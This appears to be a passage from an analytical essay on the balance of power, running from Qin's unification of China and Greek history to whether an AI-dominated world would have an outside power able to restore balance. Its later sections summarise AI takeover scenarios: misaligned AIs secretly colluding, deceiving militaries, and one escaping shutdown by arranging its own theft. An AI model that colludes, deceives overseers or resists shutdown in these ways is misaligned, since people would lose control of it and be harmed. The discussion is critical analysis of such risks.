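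The decade count doesn't show whether a system can recover its balance after losing it, which matters for closed systems. A system that stays divided for 300 years and then spends 300 years under an empire counts as balanced half the time, and so does one that switches every thirty years, even though the first lost its balance once and never recovered it. The eight cases also amount to fewer than eight independent tests, because the Greek states and Rome each appear in more than one. Empires probably left more records than the leagues of small states that held out against them, which would make hegemony easier to find.

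The group's definition of a system causes a further problem, because it counts an outside power as a member as soon as the others have to take it into account. Persia therefore belonged to the Greek system, and its subsidies look like ordinary balancing by a member. This definition is reasonable for testing Waltz's theory, but it hides many of the rescues by outside powers that Dehio thought decisive.

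### Newcomers that conquest creates

Citing Dehio, Kaufman and colleagues also proposed that a growing system is more likely to stay balanced, because conquest pushes the peoples beyond the border to form their own states. Assyria fits this well. Its kings raided and taxed the Medes of western Iran for generations. By the late seventh century BC the Medes had a kingdom of their own, and in 612 BC they helped Babylon destroy Nineveh, the Assyrian capital.

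The newcomers ended Assyrian hegemony only after Assyria had dominated the Near East for more than a century. The Persians, who lived beyond the Medes, then took over the Median kingdom around 550 BC and conquered Babylon in 539.

The Parthians and the German tribes, as newcomers to the system, kept Rome from expanding much further, but they did not free the states Rome had already absorbed, such as Greece, Egypt and Carthage. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may obstruct an empire without restoring a true balance. Their hypothesis therefore explains why empires stop growing better than it explains why would-be hegemons fail.

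One state can also dominate a system without turning it into an empire. Between 1300 and 1900, China was by far the strongest state in East Asia and treated Korea and Vietnam as subordinates, but both kept their own kings for most of that time. In his chapter on this system, David Kang attributes its stability to trade, Chinese identity and an accepted ranking of states, as well as to China's strength.

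In an earlier article, *The Fragmentation and Consolidation of International Systems* (1997), Kaufman tried to explain why some systems break into many states while others come together under a few. Insecurity gives every state a reason to expand. How far it can expand depends partly on identity, because people attached to their own city or nation are more likely to rebel against foreign rule, and partly on administration, because a ruler can hold only as much land as officials and messengers can control. When someone develops a better way to govern, a system that has been divided for centuries can come together quickly. If so, a closed system is fairly safe from domination by one member until a member learns how to govern all of it.

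### How Qin conquered the Chinese states

Waltz cited ancient China as evidence that states behave alike wherever they compete. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui agrees about the behaviour but points out that the Chinese system ended under one ruler. She dates the system from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, a large power in the south.

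The balance among the ancient Chinese states worked for three centuries. Jin checked Chu in 632 BC, and the two competed for most of the next century, but neither could win. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overreached, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473 BC. Wei then tried to dominate the centre and lost to Qi. Wu and Yue both lay on the southeastern edge, so strong newcomers were still joining the system.

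Qin lay on the western edge, was weaker than the other great powers, and acted as a balancer. Jin and Chu both courted it, and in 505 BC it saved Chu from Wu. It then lost valuable land to Wei, and in 356 BC its rulers began a programme of reform.

Qin replaced hereditary nobles with officials appointed for their ability, and set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced above what he needed to live. It introduced universal conscription, rewarded victorious soldiers with land, honours and servants, and punished desertion with torture or death. Few of these measures were new. Qin took many from Wei, but applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before.

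Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of the 51. The other states answered these attacks with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three beat it, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

The response was weak partly because the six other states were busy fighting one another, which they did in 27 of the 95 wars. They also had trouble telling which state was most dangerous. Qi was stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against Qi, which they crushed in 284 BC. Qin was plainly the main threat only after that, and by then most of its rivals had lost the strength to resist it.

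The Chinese called uniting the weaker states against Qin *hezong*, and Qin's policy of dividing them *lianheng*. In 312 BC, Qin was still weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 li of territory to abandon Qi (a li was about half a kilometre). Chu accepted, and Qin handed over 6 li. Chu's king angrily launched two badly planned attacks while Qi looked on, and lost 600 li of his own land and two cities. Qin had also tricked Wei in an earlier war, when a Qin general invited Wei's commander to peace talks and took him prisoner.

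Zhao was the last state able to resist Qin on its own. It had built up a strong cavalry, but used it to take land from weaker neighbours. In 279 BC it made peace with Qin, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu. When Qin attacked Zhao in 262 BC, Zhao held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Zhao's best general dismissed.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states combined could no longer match it. But ten years later an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after this, although the system had supposedly been doomed for a century.

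Qin's victims had little chance to catch up by copying it. Defeat gives a state more reason to reform but leaves it with fewer resources to do so, and Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its enemies could not rebuild their armies. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up land without a fight. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought that states that submitted to Qin lost their land bit by bit, while those that kept rescuing weak neighbours wore out their own armies.

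From 236 BC, Qin tried to conquer whole states rather than pieces of their land, and it bribed their courts to keep them from helping one another. It conquered all six rival states between 230 and 221 BC. Qin gained from these conquests because its administration could turn each state into new prefectures and counties. The conquered states had made this easier by building orderly bureaucracies, which Qin could take over intact.

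The new dynasty lasted only until 206 BC. Its first emperor pushed into the surrounding frontiers and demanded so much labour, tax and military service that rebellions broke out all over the empire when he died. The rebels restored the old system of states only briefly before the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire, using the administration that Qin had left behind.

### Why Europe turned out differently

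Hui offers a rival to Dehio's explanation of Europe's long balance. The early would-be hegemons, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices instead of building up their own administrations as Qin had. This brought in soldiers and money quickly, but lenders demanded control of future taxes, officials who had bought their posts kept much of the revenue, and unpaid armies mutinied. Even a victorious king could rarely afford to hold the territory he had taken, so wars tended to leave borders roughly where they had been.

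The French Revolution removed many of these weaknesses, and Napoleon's France was the closest Europe came to a Qin. But when Napoleon raised 600,000 men to invade Russia in 1812, he relied on allies for half of them. The king of Qin raised the same number from his own subjects to conquer Chu, although France alone probably had more people (25 million) than all the Chinese states together (20 million). Because Napoleon needed other countries' soldiers, he could not treat defeated armies as Qin had, and his allies could change sides.

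If Hui is right, Europe avoided an empire for much of its history because its strongest kings governed badly, and Dehio gave outside powers too much credit for the failure of early attempts to build one. Outside powers matter more after 1789. Hui writes that Napoleon was on the verge of putting Europe on the Chinese path to a single empire, and that Britain used its wealth to draw away France's allies. When a would-be hegemon governs well, its neighbours have more need of help from a power it cannot reach.

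### Who could have helped the Chinese states

The six states had no outside power like Britain to help them against Qin. Herding peoples lived to the north and west, but none of them could match a great power. In 318 BC, while several eastern states were attacking Qin, one of these peoples, the Yiqu, attacked it from behind. They won a battle but were too weak to do much more, and Qin annexed them in 272 BC. The Xiongnu later built the first great steppe empire on China's border, but they united only after Qin had conquered the six states and driven the Xiongnu off their pastures.

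In ancient China, land outside the state system helped the would-be hegemon. In 316 BC Qin conquered Shu, a farming kingdom in the Sichuan basin that most of Qin's rivals could not easily reach, and later used its grain and soldiers against Chu. China at this time had no outside power to restore balance, but it still had room to expand. A more fully closed system might have been safer in this respect, because Qin could have grown only by taking from rivals who could see what they were losing.

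Qin needed decades to wear down the six states. A strong state beyond its reach could have given them more time and would have made it harder for Qin to concentrate on one enemy at once. We cannot say that this would have saved them, because Qin bribed ministers and deceived kings in every alliance it faced, and it might have done the same to a distant ally.

### Persia and the Greek cities

The Greeks did have a great power next door in Persia, which ruled from the Aegean to the Indus. At first it tried to conquer them. Its king invaded Greece in 480 BC, but an alliance led by Sparta and Athens defeated him. In a chapter on Persia in the book edited by Kaufman and colleagues, Little finds that the Aegean and the Hellespont, the strait between Europe and Asia, were an important barrier to Persian expansion.

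Athens turned the alliance against Persia into an empire over the Aegean, and from 431 BC it fought Sparta for the leadership of Greece. Sparta had the better army but could not afford a large fleet. After Athens lost a great expedition to Sicily in 413 BC, Persia began paying for Spartan ships, and in return Sparta recognised the Persian king's claim to the Greek cities of Asia Minor. Athens surrendered in 404 BC. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war, reports that the exile Alcibiades advised a Persian governor to let neither side win outright, so that the Greeks would wear each other out.

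Sparta then became the hegemon and sent an army into Asia Minor. Persia now paid Athens, Thebes, Corinth and Argos to fight Sparta, and in 394 BC a Persian fleet with an Athenian admiral destroyed the Spartan navy. When Athens began to recover its old power, the Persian king changed sides again. The peace he dictated in 386 BC gave him the Greek cities of Asia Minor and declared the rest independent of one another.

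Persia thus helped bring down two Greek hegemons within twenty years, mostly with money. It might have preferred to rule Greece, but it had failed to conquer it, and keeping it divided was the next best thing. The mainland cities wanted much the same, and those in Asia Minor suffered for it. It is harder to judge how decisive the money was, because Athens had already lost many ships and men in Sicily. But Sparta could hardly have beaten Athens at sea without a large fleet, and it had no other way to pay for one.

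### Twenty-one leaps in the size of states

Persia had itself begun as a *marcher state*, a state on the border of an older system, often newer and more warlike than the states at its centre. Inoue, Álvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing World-Systems*, asked how often such states produced the largest increases in empire size. They studied Mesopotamia, Egypt, South Asia, East Asia, and a "central" system that formed when Egypt and Mesopotamia merged around 1500 BC and eventually grew to cover the world.

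They counted a leap whenever the largest state in one of these systems covered at least a third more land than the average of the three previous peaks. This has happened twenty-one times since the early Bronze Age. For each leap, they checked whether the state, before it began to expand, lay on the edge of a region of older states, had smaller towns and a simpler society, had taken up farming or become a state only recently, and had poorer land.

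| What produced the leap | Number of leaps |
|---|---|
| Conquest by a state on the edge of the old centre | 6⅓ |
| Probably the same | 2 |
| The same, combined with an internal revolt | 2 |
| Conquest by a people from further out, such as steppe nomads | 2⅓ |
| A change of dynasty within an old state | 6⅓ |
| Expansion by an old state under pressure from its border | 2 |

Conquerors from outside the old centre account for 12⅔ of the 21 leaps, or 60 per cent. The fraction arises because Inoue and colleagues divide one leap, which peaked in East Asia in 176 BC, among Qin, the Han dynasty and the Xiongnu. Without the probable cases and those that involved a revolt, the figure falls to 8⅔, or 41 per cent. The claim that most leaps came from the edge therefore depends on four uncertain or mixed cases.

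Marcher states have several possible advantages. A state on the edge may have no strong enemy behind it, so it can concentrate its army on one side. It has less invested in old institutions, so it can adopt new methods more easily, as Qin did. Life on a hostile frontier may also make its people more loyal to one another. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun thought that such loyalty brought new dynasties to power. In his view, comfort destroyed that loyalty within three or four generations, and the next group from the frontier then took over.

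These figures do not show that a typical outsider is likely to conquer. Inoue and colleagues began with states that had grown very large and traced where they came from, so the count leaves out every border state that attacked and failed, or never attacked. Suppose there were 100 old central states and 200 border states, and 8 of the central states and 13 of the border states became great conquerors. Border states would have produced most of the conquerors, even though each had a 6.5 per cent chance of becoming one, compared with 8 per cent for a central state.

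Land area is also an imperfect measure of conquest. The Xiongnu and the eastern Turks controlled huge stretches of sparsely populated grassland and extracted tribute from China without ruling it. Of the three steppe empires in the study, only the Mongols conquered China. The measure can miss important conquests too. Inoue and colleagues name Macedon and Rome among the most famous marcher states, but Rein Taagepera's estimates, the study's main source, show that Alexander's empire and Rome's each covered slightly less land at their peak than Persia's did. A marcher state can therefore conquer a whole system of states without exceeding the largest earlier empire in area.

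A state that arms against outsiders can turn on the neighbours it was supposed to protect, even if the outsiders never conquer anyone. Under pressure, Assyria copied iron weapons and armour from Urartu, a rival on its northern border, reorganised its army, and used it to conquer its other neighbours. The Han emperor Wu expanded in all directions while fighting the Xiongnu. Outside attacks may still unite their victims, as Mackinder thought.

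### Macedon and Rome

Macedon and Rome both entered Greece at the invitation of Greeks. In the 350s BC, Thebes and its allies were losing a war against Phocis, a small state that had seized the treasury at Delphi to pay for mercenaries. They asked for help from Philip II, king of Macedon, on the northern edge of the Greek world. Philip defeated Phocis and gained a recognised place in Greek affairs. In 338 BC he beat Athens and Thebes, which had been slow to join forces against him, and put nearly all the mainland cities into a league under his command.

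The Greeks could still turn to another outsider, Persia. In 340 BC, Persian governors sent money, food and soldiers to Perinthus while Philip was besieging it, and he failed to take the city. Philip's son Alexander invaded Persia in 334 BC and conquered it within a few years, removing the only outside power that might have restored the balance in Greece.

After Alexander's death his generals divided the empire, and three large kingdoms emerged, based in Macedon, Syria and Egypt. They roughly balanced one another for most of the third century BC. Then a child inherited the throne of Egypt, and the kings of Macedon and Syria began taking its possessions. In 201 BC the island republic of Rhodes and the kingdom of Pergamum, both too weak to stop the two kings alone, asked Rome for help.

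At first Rome helped the Greeks and then left. It defeated Macedon in 197 BC, declared the Greeks free, and had withdrawn its troops by 194. The Aetolians, who had fought on Rome's side and thought their reward too small, then invited the king of Syria into Greece. Rome returned, defeated him, and gave much of his land in Asia Minor to Rhodes and Pergamum. So far, Rhodes and Pergamum had good reason to be pleased that they had asked Rome for help.

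But no power in the region could now resist Rome, and it began to punish allies as well as enemies. When Rome next went to war with Macedon, Rhodes offered to mediate, and Rome took offence. After abolishing the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC, Rome stripped Rhodes of most of its mainland territory and set up a free port on Delos that took much of Rhodes's trade. In 146 BC it destroyed Corinth and turned Macedonia into a province. Roman rule over Greece had taken fifty-five years to develop, and the Romans probably did not plan it when they answered the first appeal.

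Some Greeks had foreseen the danger. According to the historian Polybius, a speaker at a peace conference in 217 BC warned that whoever won the war between Rome and Carthage would not be content with Italy and Sicily. In 201 BC, Rome defeated Carthage, the only western power that could have checked it, and Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help that same year.

The same thing happened in Mexico, which Inoue and colleagues leave out of their count. The Aztecs were a marcher people who had arrived as hunter-gatherers, settled on an uninhabited island and worked as mercenaries before conquering the older states around them. The state of Tlaxcala was still holding out against them when the Spaniards landed in 1519. Tlaxcala joined the Spaniards, supplied many of the soldiers who destroyed the Aztec capital in 1521, and then lived under Spanish rule, although with more privileges than its neighbours.

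### When an open edge protects

Suppose that the smaller states in a closed system have a 50 per cent chance of staying independent over some period. An outside power raises their chance of surviving a hegemon from within to 80 per cent, but it may also conquer them itself. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, they stay independent 64 per cent of the time and are better off with the outsider. They are worse off once it exceeds 37.5 per cent, because 80 per cent of 62.5 per cent is 50 per cent. The true figure can't be determined from any existing count of cases. The decade count leaves out most of the outsiders' part in a rescue, and the count of leaps leaves out the outsiders that never conquered anyone.

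An open edge also has drawbacks when no conquest follows. Inoue and colleagues cite the historian Victor Lieberman, who compared regions of Europe and Asia by how exposed they were to invaders from the steppe and the sea. Burma, Siam, Vietnam, Russia, France and Japan were relatively sheltered, and Lieberman argues that this helped them build strong states with a common culture. Invasion slowed the same process in India and much of southwest Asia. Shelter from outsiders can therefore help smaller states build the internal strength that a closed system depends on, though it helps a would-be hegemon in the same way.

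The cases suggest that an outsider is safest when it can send money or ships but cannot easily send and keep an army. Persia after 479 BC and Britain in its dealings with the continent were both in this position. Macedon, however, shared a land border with the Greeks, and Rome had learned to move and supply large armies by sea during its wars with Carthage. Good intentions at the start were a poor guide to later conduct, since even Rome withdrew at first, in 194 BC.

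Having more than one outsider also helps, provided they are rivals. Perinthus survived because Persia did not want Macedon to control the straits. Rhodes had no other power to ask for help once Rome took offence. For most of Dehio's four centuries, Europe had powers on both its western and eastern edges, and neither could have taken over the continent without alarming the other. Even when the last two of these powers divided Europe in 1945, western Europe kept its self-government, largely because the Americans wanted to keep the Soviet Union out.

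## Whether a world run on AI would have an outside

Persia, Britain and the United States could rescue other states because they had money, ships and soldiers that the would-be hegemon did not control. In an *AI order*, where AI systems do most economic, administrative and military work, a rescuer would need powerful AI of its own or some way to stay strong without it. Several writers argue, for different reasons, that no such rescuer would exist. One developer or state might get too far ahead, competition might make everyone depend on AI, or rival AI systems might make a deal at people's expense.

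### A lead that nobody can close

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a power that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, so by definition a singleton faces no outside power. AI could produce a singleton if one developer or state gained a decisive lead and used it to stop others from catching up.

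Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because political units have grown from bands to nation states. Carneiro used the same trend, so the doubts about his forecast apply here too. Bostrom also sees benefits, since a singleton could end arms races. But a bad singleton would face none of the outside checks that states face today. A state that governs badly may fall behind its competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration, or learn from better-run neighbours.

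A leader might not need to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks whether economic growth alone could be enough. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But once AI and robots can do people's work, a country can turn its output directly into more workers, so its growth rate may rise as its economy gets larger. In Forethought's simplest model, each economy follows

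Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and grows at 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 and grows at 2 per cent. After 30 years the leader has 600 units and the rest have 100. Three years later it has 6,000 and they have about 118, so its share has gone from 60 to 98 per cent. The formula soon gives an infinite output, so it can only describe the period before some resource runs short.

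In this model, countries that trade freely count as one economy, so a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

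The main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest is that others can copy its technology. China and Japan caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. To prevent this, the leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and machines abroad, although those sales would make it richer. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI systems might earn the most by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, and so might an American-led bloc that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind.

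The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from a history of how Europe's economy pulled ahead of China's and sets out policies to keep the United States in the lead. But a government can want to lead and still want to keep its export sales.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human engineers would know enough to leak them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a lot to assume, because other states would see the leader's share rising, and some of them have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Forethought also sets aside whether they would intervene. Slower growth would give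 them more time to form a coalition. They have decades in the example above, but if economies doubled every few months, the leader might pass them while they were still negotiating.

Members of a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world might also fear being left behind themselves. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Rhodes and Pergamum were allies of Rome, and their position changed once the common enemy was gone. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments might overcome this fear. A single country would have less of a problem because its government could stop its regions from splitting off.

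Space would make the system open again in Mackinder's sense, since nearly all of the solar system is unclaimed. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If one country could collect much of the rest before anyone else, it could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Qin gained a similar advantage from Shu, which its rivals could not easily reach. Settlements in space could become outside powers only if the leader lost control of them.

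Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and thinks this plausible but unlikely. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of machinery that copied itself, doubling every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion of machinery, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, though it later raised its estimate of how fast machinery might multiply. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise treats an extreme concentration of the world economy as an unlikely outcome with very large effects.

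### Competition that leaves no holdouts

An AI order could also be closed without conquest or a runaway leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need helped bring about mass schooling and wider political rights. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't, and states will be under similar pressure from their military and economic rivals. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

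Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run on AI to one funded by oil revenue, which needs its taxpayers' cooperation less. They also point out that even dictators have depended on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. A government with automated forces would not face this risk, and it could detect and stop a revolt much earlier.

A country could choose to keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least power. Suppose two countries start with equal strength. One hands most of its work to AI and grows at 10 per cent a year, while the other does not and grows at 3 per cent. After about seventeen years the first is three times as strong, enough to conquer the second even if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. In such a world, people who had lost control of their own government would have no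 strong, human-run state to help them, even if there were still nearly two hundred states and a working balance of power.

The holdout may not need to keep up, because a modest nuclear force can protect a much weaker country. A state could also automate its factories while keeping people in command of its army. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, including taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight of important decisions. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such rules reduce output, the more reason companies and governments have to get around them.

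*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a fair objection, since workers who lose their jobs can vote, strike and riot long before the economy can do without them. But if they succeed in only one country, that country becomes a holdout. To stop the process, they would have to succeed in most of the leading countries at about the same time.

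### Bargains between rival AIs

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a more deliberate route. The leading American and Chinese AI systems are both *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their makers and users did not intend and would reject. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against people. Each convinces its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and so gains control of arms and factories. The two AIs then propose a peace deal in which they would together design a new system, Consensus-1, to replace them both and serve both nations. Consensus-1 actually serves the aims of the two AIs, and it has no rival.

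The AIs can trust this deal because they carry it out in stages, under inspection. If one side breaks it when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, that side has to fight the new system, which already runs 30 per cent of its machines, as well as everything the other side has. Cheating therefore becomes more dangerous as the exchange goes on. Human rulers have rarely had such a safeguard. Qin, for example, could break its promise of land to Chu because Chu had already given up its ally.

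The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds an American AI that serves people as intended. A misaligned rival AI expects its American developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with China's leading AI. The rival then offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. They use it as an outside power, much as Rhodes and Pergamum used Rome.

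The two misaligned AIs then threaten war using drones, missiles and biological weapons, and settle with the aligned one. Together they get three quarters of space. The aligned AI keeps Earth and the last quarter of space for the United States and its allies. China's government and other authoritarian ones later fall when the AIs they had relied on abandon them. People keep a share because a strong AI represents them. The misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because they are less afraid of war.

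These stories show how such a bargain might work, but not how likely it is. *AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Two other endings were tried for the later scenario, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. But the later scenario acknowledges taking the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two are not independent support for it. Both also assume that the AIs can communicate without their owners noticing, and that each can find out what the other wants. If either assumption is wrong, mistrust might prevent the AIs from reaching a bargain, as it often has between states.

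### People as a small state between rivals

If rival misaligned AIs did stay apart, people might survive between them as small states have survived between great powers. Siam stayed independent in the late nineteenth century between British Burma and French Indochina, though it lost outlying territory to both Britain and France. In 1896 the two powers agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. But Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795.

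Suppose two rival AIs have 45 units of power each and people have 10. If one AI took all 10, it would lead by 55 to 45, so the other has a reason to defend people. But if each took 5, they would stay equal at 50 each. People are therefore safe only while the AIs cannot agree on a division or cannot trust each other to keep to it. Poland's neighbours divided the country through ordinary treaties, and the staged exchange in *AI 2027* would make such a deal easier.

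People can survive in this way only if the rivalry lasts, and it ends if one AI wins or the two merge. As the AI Futures Project notes, two allied AIs would each do best to cooperate until one could seize power alone, so their alliance holds only while neither can. Any restraint towards people that depends on fear of a rival also lasts only that long.

Each AI also has to gain something from leaving people independent. Britain and France benefited from Siam's independence because it kept their soldiers apart, and other small states have offered a great power harbours, trade or recruits. Rival AIs might at first need people to build things, sign orders and make their rule look legitimate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the AIs would need people less and less. Whether they spared people might then depend on how little they would give up by it. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs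 care little for Earth and give it up easily, but an AI that wanted Earth's land and energy would have a reason to take them.

Finally, someone has to be able to rescue people if the rivals agree to divide them or if one rival wins. Outside powers used to do this for small states. Britain, which had joined the other great powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality in 1839, went to war when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918 because Germany lost to a coalition that could draw on Britain and America. Poland returned to the map the same year, after an absence of 123 years, because all three empires that had divided it had collapsed.

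Outside powers also helped to keep rivalries going, since the losing side on the continent could get help from abroad. They had much less effect on whether a small state was worth preserving, which depended mostly on what its neighbours wanted. An AI order without an outside power would therefore have no rescuer and would lose one of the things that keep rivalries going, at a time when people had less to offer the rivals. An aligned AI could act as the rescuer, as it does in the 2026 scenario. But it would be part of the system, and people would depend on it staying both strong and loyal.

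### How long an AI regime could last

Empires have often fallen because officials rebelled or heirs changed course, and Caplan thought that even a world dictatorship would have to solve the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of human mental work, could remove most of these internal weaknesses.

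A regime could store its aims digitally and keep several copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit between checks, and the errors are independent, a majority of the copies will have that bit wrong about three times in a trillion. The regime could also staff itself with copies of an AI system it had already tested, and restore the original whenever one began to behave differently. It would then not have to survive a ruler's death or teach loyalty to each new generation of officials. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years if it had enough power to defend itself against outside threats. They claim only that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will build it.

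Their argument is a good reply to Kant, who expected a ruler's orders to lose force as they travelled, but a less complete reply to Gibbon. A regime could preserve its aims perfectly and still handle a new problem badly, and officials copied from one original would all tend to make the same mistake. In a divided world, other states would survive such a failure and could exploit it or help repair the damage. With no outsiders, a mistake might bring down the regime and everyone in it, or go uncorrected for a very long time.

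Such a regime also depends on its founders having made AI that reliably shares their aims. If they failed, their AI officials might preserve different aims just as reliably.

### If organisations change slowly

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI will change the world as fast as its capabilities improve. They compare it with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they first had to change their layout and how they organised work. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, and are sceptical of a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani again argued that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects.

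If companies and governments adopt AI slowly, a developer with much better models could not quickly turn them into an unbeatable economy or army. Companies would first have to reorganise their work, and governments would have to change laws and train staff. This would give rivals time to copy the models, and many independent states and firms would remain.

The best evidence for faster change comes from inside an AI company. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, judged that the evidence in a February report by the developer Anthropic on the risks of automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It found that a staff survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, and that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating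 it. In November, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research by October 2026, and estimated that progress there had become faster.

Such a change can widen a lead quickly. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and its pace doubles while its rival's stays the same. Over the next year it makes two years' progress at the old rate and the rival makes one, so its lead grows from six months' worth of progress to eighteen. If the rival's pace doubles too, or if the rival can copy the leader's work, the gap grows less or may even close.

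Research inside an AI company could speed up in this way even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about everyone else. Such a company has good reason to use its own product early, while armies and tax offices may take much longer. If so, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not stop one company from gaining a large research lead over other developers. To turn that lead into world power, the company would still need factories, energy and a government that did not stop it.

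Slow change is a stronger argument against fearing a sudden singleton than against fearing gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and still leave people without power. Slow change would give voters time to act while governments still needed their work and taxes. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use that time to make society more resilient. Even so, a state that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same.

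## How separate today's AI suppliers, chips and models are

To restore balance in an order that depends on AI, an outside power would need chips, data centres and models that a would-be hegemon could not cut off. Dozens of companies in several countries sell AI today, but most of them depend on the same few suppliers. A company or state would count as an outside power only if it could keep working after the leading one turned hostile. How long it could do so varies widely across chips, data centres, rented services and models.

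### Advanced chip manufacture

Nvidia and most other AI chip designers pay a *foundry*, a manufacturer that builds chips to other firms' designs, to make their chips. The largest foundry by far is TSMC of Taiwan. It took 72.5 per cent of the world foundry market between April and June, the research firm TrendForce estimates (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its nearest rivals in the same survey were Samsung of South Korea, with 5.9 per cent, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, with 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares include simple chips for cars and appliances, and production of AI chips is even more concentrated. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store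 data, at 62 per cent.

If the factories in Taiwan stopped, the AI chips already in data centres would keep working, probably for years. Their owners could add few new ones, because no other foundry comes near TSMC's volume and an advanced factory takes years to build. This would also hurt the United States, the leading AI state, because it depends on factories outside its borders. Those factories depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

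China has gone furthest towards making AI chips without foreign help, because American export controls left it little choice. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun to produce its own immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, against ASML's 130, and notes that China's EUV prototype has not yet made a chip. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported in October that China was still far behind in EUV.

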